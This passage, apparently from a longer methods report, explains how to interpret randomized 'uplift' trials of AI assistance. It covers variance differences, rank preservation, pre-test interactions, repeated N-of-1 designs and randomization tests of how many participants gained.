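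Pooling uplift trials would be worthwhile if enough of them reported each arm's mean, SD and size for a graded outcome. Trials could report the standard error of each arm's mean instead of the SD, because multiplying it by the square root of the arm's size gives the SD. Nine trials with 75 people per arm would together have the about 630 people per arm needed to detect treatment effects whose SD is half that of the control arm's outcomes. But those trials would have to test similar AI systems on similar tasks. If developers replace their models every few months, trials run a year apart may not be testing the same treatment.

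### A narrower spread and bigger gains for weaker participants

People often say that AI assistance levels performance. This can mean that scores are less spread out with the AI or that people who were weak to begin with gained more from it, and the two claims need different evidence.

If the AI really narrows the spread of scores, people with lower unaided scores must gain more on average, because the variance can fall only if gains covary negatively with unaided scores. But larger average gains for weaker people don't guarantee a narrower spread. In the earlier population where people keep 0.6 of their distance from the mean, weaker people always gain more on average, yet the SD ratio ranged from 0.85 to 1.17, depending on how much new variation the AI added. At 1.17, the AI makes scores more spread out, even though someone who would score 30 unaided gains twice as much on average as someone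 who would score 50.

If everyone takes a pre-test, researchers can check directly whether weaker participants gain more from the AI, but they have to compare those gains with changes in the control arm. Suppose pre-test and final scores without the AI both average 40, with the same SD and a correlation of 0.6. People who score 30 on the pre-test will average 34 on the final task without any help, because some of them were unlucky the first time, and people who score 50 will average 46. If the AI adds exactly 12 points for everyone, low scorers in the AI arm improve by 16 points and high scorers by 8, which looks like levelling. In the control arm, low scorers improve by 4 points and high scorers drop by 4, and subtracting those changes leaves a gain of 12 points for both groups.

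## What a rejection shows about who gains

Suppose an uplift trial has avoided the problems with scoring and dropout, and a test rejects a constant effect because the AI arm's scores are more spread out. Readers could take this to mean any of four things:

1. The AI did not help everyone equally.
2. Some people gained more than the average.
3. The strongest participants gained the most.
4. A particular person, such as the top scorer in the AI arm, gained a lot.

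The rejection is evidence for only the first two claims. If gains are not all equal, at least one must be above the average and at least one below it, so claim 2 follows from claim 1. But it doesn't show how many people gain more than the average, or how much more. Ding and colleagues point out that rejecting a constant effect doesn't show where the variation comes from.

### Three explanations for the same scores

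Suppose a trial is so large that sampling error is negligible. Scores follow a bell curve in both arms, with a mean of 40 and an SD of 15 in the control arm and a mean of 55 and an SD of 20 in the AI arm. The average gain is 15 points, and the unequal SDs rule out a constant effect. These results are consistent with at least three very different accounts of who gained.

Two of them are the extreme cases described earlier for these SDs. If everyone keeps the same rank, someone who would score 55 alone scores 75 with the AI, and someone who would score 25 alone scores 35. If the AI reverses the ranking, the person at 55 drops to 35 and the person at 25 rises to 75. Gains may also be unrelated to unaided scores. People at every level then gain 15 points on average, with individual gains varying around that average with an SD of √(400 − 225), or about 13.2.

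| | Ranks kept | Gains unrelated to unaided score | Ranks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's two scores | 1 | 0.75 | −1 |
| SD of gains | 5 | 13.2 | 35 |
| Gain of a person who scores 55 alone | 20 | 15 on average | −20 |
| Gain of a person who scores 25 alone | 10 | 15 on average | 50 |
| Share of people who do worse with the AI | 0.1% | 13% | 33% |

All three accounts produce exactly the same two bell curves, so no test on the two arms' scores can distinguish between them. In each, the same share of people reaches any given score. For example, about 11% reach 80 with the AI, compared with 0.4% without it. The accounts differ in who makes up that 11%. If ranks are kept, they are the people who would score above 59 alone, and if ranks are reversed, they are the people who would score below 21.

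Choosing an account requires an assumption about how a person's scores with and without AI are related. The most convenient is rank preservation, which assumes that each person would have the same rank in both arms, because it lets researchers read gains from the percentiles. The 84th percentile is 55 in the control arm and 75 in the AI arm, so a person who would be at that percentile in both arms gains 20 points. Without rank preservation, the 20 points is only a difference between the two distributions. The assumption can't be exactly true when luck affects scores, since people don't keep the same rank even on two unaided tasks. It is a better approximation if the AI mostly speeds up work that people already know how to do than if success depends on a new skill, such as questioning a chatbot.

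Rank reversal is not believable, as noted earlier. It is believable that gains are unrelated to unaided scores, but this requires a correlation of exactly 0.75 between each person's two scores. If the correlation is higher, people with higher unaided scores gain more on average, and if it is lower, they gain less.

A correlation of 0.6 would be quite ordinary. Ding and colleagues suggest picturing it as 60% of people keeping their rank and the other 40% getting a new rank at random. Someone who scores 55 alone gains 20 points if she keeps her rank. If she gets a random rank, her expected score is still 55, so she gains nothing on average. Her expected gain is therefore 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. By the same calculation, someone who scores 25 alone can expect to gain 18 points. As in the earlier levelling example, weaker people gain more on average, even though the AI spreads scores out.

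### What the direction of the difference shows

We can learn something from which arm has the larger variance. Rearranging the variance identity gives

Cov(Y(0), gain) = ½ [Var Y(1) − Var Y(0) − Var(gain)].

A smaller variance in the AI arm makes the covariance between gains and unaided scores negative, so people with higher unaided scores tend to gain less. Ding and colleagues credit this result to a 2015 paper by Stephen Raudenbush and Howard Bloom, and extend it into a formal test that adjusts for measured characteristics. Suppose the SDs were 20 in the control arm and 15 in the AI arm. The gains would have a variance of at least 25, so the covariance would be −100 or lower. On the best-fitting straight line of gains against unaided scores, someone whose unaided score was 20 points above the control mean would gain at least 5 points less than average.

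If the AI arm has the larger variance, the sign of this covariance depends on how much gains vary, which the trial can't tell us. We can instead start from the AI score and subtract the gain to get the unaided score. This gives

Cov(Y(1), gain) = ½ [Var Y(1) − Var Y(0) + Var(gain)],

which must be positive. The three accounts show the difference between the two results:

| Covariance of gains with | Ranks kept | Gains unrelated | Ranks reversed |
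|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | 75 | 0 | −525 |
| Score with the AI | 100 | 175 | 700 |

A wider spread in the AI arm implies that people who score well with the AI tend to have gained more than average, but it doesn't show that people who were already strong gained more. The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because the gain is part of the AI score. The covariance between the gain and the AI score is positive even when the two arms have equal variances, as long as gains vary.

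A rejection also doesn't show how much a particular high scorer gained. A volunteer who scores 75 with the AI gained 20 points if the AI preserves the volunteers' ranks and 50 if it reverses them. If gains are unrelated to unaided scores, volunteers who score 75 with the AI gained 24 points on average, but about one in twelve of them gained less than 10.

In medical trials, researchers often call patients "responders" if their improvement passes some threshold. Munkholm and colleagues simulate a trial of 30 patients to show how ranking people on a drug by their improvement, then dividing them into responders and non-responders, can make the drug seem to have worked better for some than for others. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, an article about Alzheimer's disease, adds that a higher share of responders in the treated arm may come from a trivial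 effect that pushes borderline patients over the threshold. The same could happen with a pass mark in an uplift trial. If the pass mark is 60 and the AI adds 3 points to everyone's score, the pass rate rises from 9% to 13% even though nobody has gained much.

Other researchers defended responder analyses in a letter. Liu, Senn and Howard (2025) reply in *Response to letter to the editor* that a trial in which each patient gets only one treatment can't measure how much treatment changes an individual's outcome. They are right, and ordinary uplift trials have the same limit.

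### When the strongest are not the highest scorers

"The strongest participants" could mean the people with the highest unaided scores or the people with the most skill. Because unaided scores are partly luck, the two definitions can give opposite answers about who gains.

In the earlier example, control scores combine skill, with an SD of 12 points, and luck, with an SD of 9. Suppose that with the AI, luck is just as large but unrelated to the luck a person would have had alone, and skill affects scores about 49% more. The AI arm's SD is then 20, so this account also fits the example exactly. Under it, the most skilled people gain the most on average. Someone whose skill is 12 points above average has an expected gain of 20.9 points, compared with 9.1 for someone whose skill is 12 points below average.

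Yet people who would score 55 alone gain 14.3 points on average, slightly less than the 15.7 points gained by those who would score 25. Many of those at 55 would owe part of their score to luck that they wouldn't have with the AI, and losing it cancels the advantage their skill gives them. Even if we could see every volunteer's score in both arms, comparing gains with unaided scores would suggest that skill made no difference.

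### Measuring skill before the trial

A pre-test of the same skill avoids this problem because luck on the pre-test is separate from luck during the trial. Researchers fit a line relating final scores to pre-test scores in each arm. The AI arm's slope minus the control arm's slope, called an interaction, estimates how much the average gain changes with each extra point on the pre-test. Ding and colleagues show that random assignment justifies this estimate in large trials even if the true relationship isn't a straight line. In that case, it describes the best straight-line summary of how gains change with the pre-test.

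If luck affects the pre-test in the example as much as it affects the final unaided task, the slope is 0.64 in the control arm and 0.95 in the AI arm. Someone who scores 15 points above the pre-test average therefore gains about 4.7 points more than average. This correctly shows that more skilled people gain more, but it understates the difference because luck makes the pre-test an imperfect measure of skill.

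Detecting this interaction with 80% power would take about 117 people per arm, compared with 96 to detect the difference in SDs. With a perfect measure of skill, 37 per arm would be enough. It is therefore worth making the pre-test longer and, if researchers suspect that skill in questioning a chatbot matters, including a short exercise in it. The result supports a claim about the average gain of people with a given pre-test score, but two people with the same score may still gain very different amounts.

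### Repeating tasks under both conditions

To find out how much a particular person gains, researchers have to observe her both with and without the AI, on more than one task in each condition. If she does only one task in each and scores 40 alone and 75 with the AI, the 35-point difference includes her luck on both tasks.

The statistician Stephen Senn has long argued that medical researchers overlook this. In *Mastering variation* (2016), he concludes that the common belief in a strong personal element in response to treatment has no sound statistical basis. In slides for a webinar on trials that repeatedly switch individual patients between treatments, Senn (2016) explains that studying personal response requires separating occasion-to-occasion variation within a patient from variation in the treatment's effect between patients.

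*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) works through a design that does this. Each patient goes through several cycles, and each cycle includes both treatments in random order. With 12 patients and 3 cycles, there are 36 treatment differences. Differences between cycles for the same patient provide 24 independent pieces of information about chance variation, and differences between the patients' averages provide 11 about variation in the effect. A single cycle would provide no separate information about chance variation, so nobody could tell whether the treatment differences varied between patients because the effect varied or because of chance.

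Some medical trials already use such repetition. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* gives each patient four blood-pressure drugs and then repeats two of them. If a patient does better on one drug both times, the season or day-to-day variation is a less likely explanation. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* describes a 15-person trial that measures each participant's response twice and correlates the two. If people really differ in how they respond, those with a large first response should tend to have a large second one.

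The correlation can be low even when the differences are real. In the example where skill matters more with the AI, expected gains have an SD of 5.9 points. Luck on two tasks adds 81 + 81 = 162 to the variance of each observed gain, so two gains from the same person have a correlation of only 0.17. According to the nitrate trial's paper, a correlation would have to be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant with 15 people. To detect the variation reliably, an uplift trial would need about 200 people with two pairs of tasks each, or roughly 30 people with five pairs each.

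Repeated tasks also allow researchers to estimate each person's gain. Araujo and colleagues recommend combining a person's own average with everyone else's results, and giving her own results more weight when there are more of them. Suppose a volunteer's average gain over three pairs is 35 points, while the average for everyone is 15. In the example, her own results get a weight of 0.39, so the best estimate of her expected gain is 15 + 0.39 × 20, or about 23 points. If she had gained 35 points on a single pair, the estimate would be between 18 and 19.

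*Submitted for Your Consideration* explains that, with some further assumptions, repeated observations on each treatment can also show what share of people don't respond at all and what share would do better on the treatment that is worse on average. In an uplift trial, that would include the share of people who do worse with the AI than without it.

*Response heterogeneity*, an article on psychiatry and chronic pain, warns that such trials are rare because they are often too long, too expensive or unethical. Trials of AI assistance probably also have the carry-over problem described earlier for antidepressants. A volunteer who learns a technique from a chatbot can still use it when she later works alone, which raises her unaided scores and makes her gain from the AI look smaller. The people who learn most from the AI could therefore seem to benefit least. Using tasks that need different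 knowledge would reduce this, but the tasks would still have to be similar enough for gains on them to be comparable.

### Counting how many people gained

Researchers can learn something about how many people gained from a treatment using only an ordinary two-arm trial, without assuming anything about ranks. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) presents a randomization test for this.

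The hypothesis is that the kth smallest gain among all n participants is at most c points or, equivalently, that at most n − k people gain more than c. In a trial of 150 people, for example, setting k = 140 and c = 20 gives the hypothesis that at most 10 people gain more than 20 points. Everyone else can gain any amount up to c, so the effect doesn't have to be constant.

The hypothesis doesn't specify most gains, so the test uses the combination that is hardest to reject. It assumes that the n − k people with unlimited gains are the top scorers in the AI arm. Their unaided scores could be arbitrarily low, so the test ranks these people last. It subtracts c from the other AI-arm scores before ranking everyone else. If the AI arm still ranks higher than chance would plausibly allow, no combination of gains that fits the hypothesis can explain the data.

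The statistic is the Stephenson rank sum. Researchers choose a number s and count the groups of s participants in which the highest score belongs to someone in the AI arm. When s is 2, this is essentially the Wilcoxon test, which adds up the AI arm's ranks. A larger s gives more weight to the highest scores, so it is better at detecting large gains by a few people. Because the statistic depends only on ranks, its distribution under random assignment is the same for every combination of gains, so researchers need to calculate it only once.

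Suppose a trial has five people in each arm, and everyone in the AI arm scores higher than everyone in the control arm. To test whether at most one of the ten people gains anything, we move the top AI scorer to the bottom. The AI arm then has ranks 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 35. Of the 252 ways to choose five people, 19 give a sum of 35 or more, so the p-value is 0.075. If we move the top two scorers, the p-value is 0.35. At the 10% level, we can therefore reject "at most one" but not "at most two", and conclude with 90% confidence that at least two of the ten people gain from the AI.

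In a revised version of the paper, Caughey and colleagues apply the method to a trial of a training course for primary school teachers, with 164 teachers in the course and 69 in the control group. They conclude with 90% confidence that at least 85 of the 233 teachers benefited and that at least 68 gained 6.66 points or more on a test of subject knowledge. The confidence level covers all such statements together, so researchers can look at many thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons.

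These results don't show that the gains differed. Running the test in both directions showed that the largest gain was at least 16.7 points and the smallest was at most 23.3, so every teacher could have gained 20 points. We can reject a constant effect this way only if the lower limit for the largest gain is above the upper limit for the smallest. The results also don't identify the 85 teachers.

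In simulated trials of 120 people, the Wilcoxon version could hardly detect any gains when the average effect was zero or negative, while versions with a larger s could detect them. But a very large s performed poorly when the average effect was positive, especially if people with high unaided outcomes gained less. Caughey and colleagues suggest starting from 6 and recommend using simulations to choose s before analysing the data. The method also requires that all possible AI arms of the same size were equally likely. It doesn't directly apply to trials that randomize within matched pairs, because an AI arm in those trials can't contain both members of a pair.

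A rejection can be informative in small studies when effects are large. Caughey and colleagues compared chromosome damage in 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene and 20 matched people who were not. They concluded that exposure would increase damage in at least 15 of the 40. The study wasn't randomized, so this conclusion depends on the matching having made the groups comparable.

The guaranteed number is often far below the true one. In another simulation, a treatment slightly harmed 114 of 120 people and greatly helped the other six. The average effect was beneficial, so the method's warning of harm was useful, but on average it could guarantee only that at least about 38 people were harmed.

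Part of this gap would remain in a trial of any size. In the example with means of 40 and 55, about 79% of people score 52 or less without the AI, but only 44% do so with it. At least 35% must therefore move from 52 or below to above 52, and so gain something. Some ways of pairing the scores from the two arms give hardly more than that, so no analysis of the two arms alone can guarantee a higher share, even though nearly everyone gains if people keep the same rank with and without the AI. For gains of more than 20 points, the guaranteed share is only about 2%.
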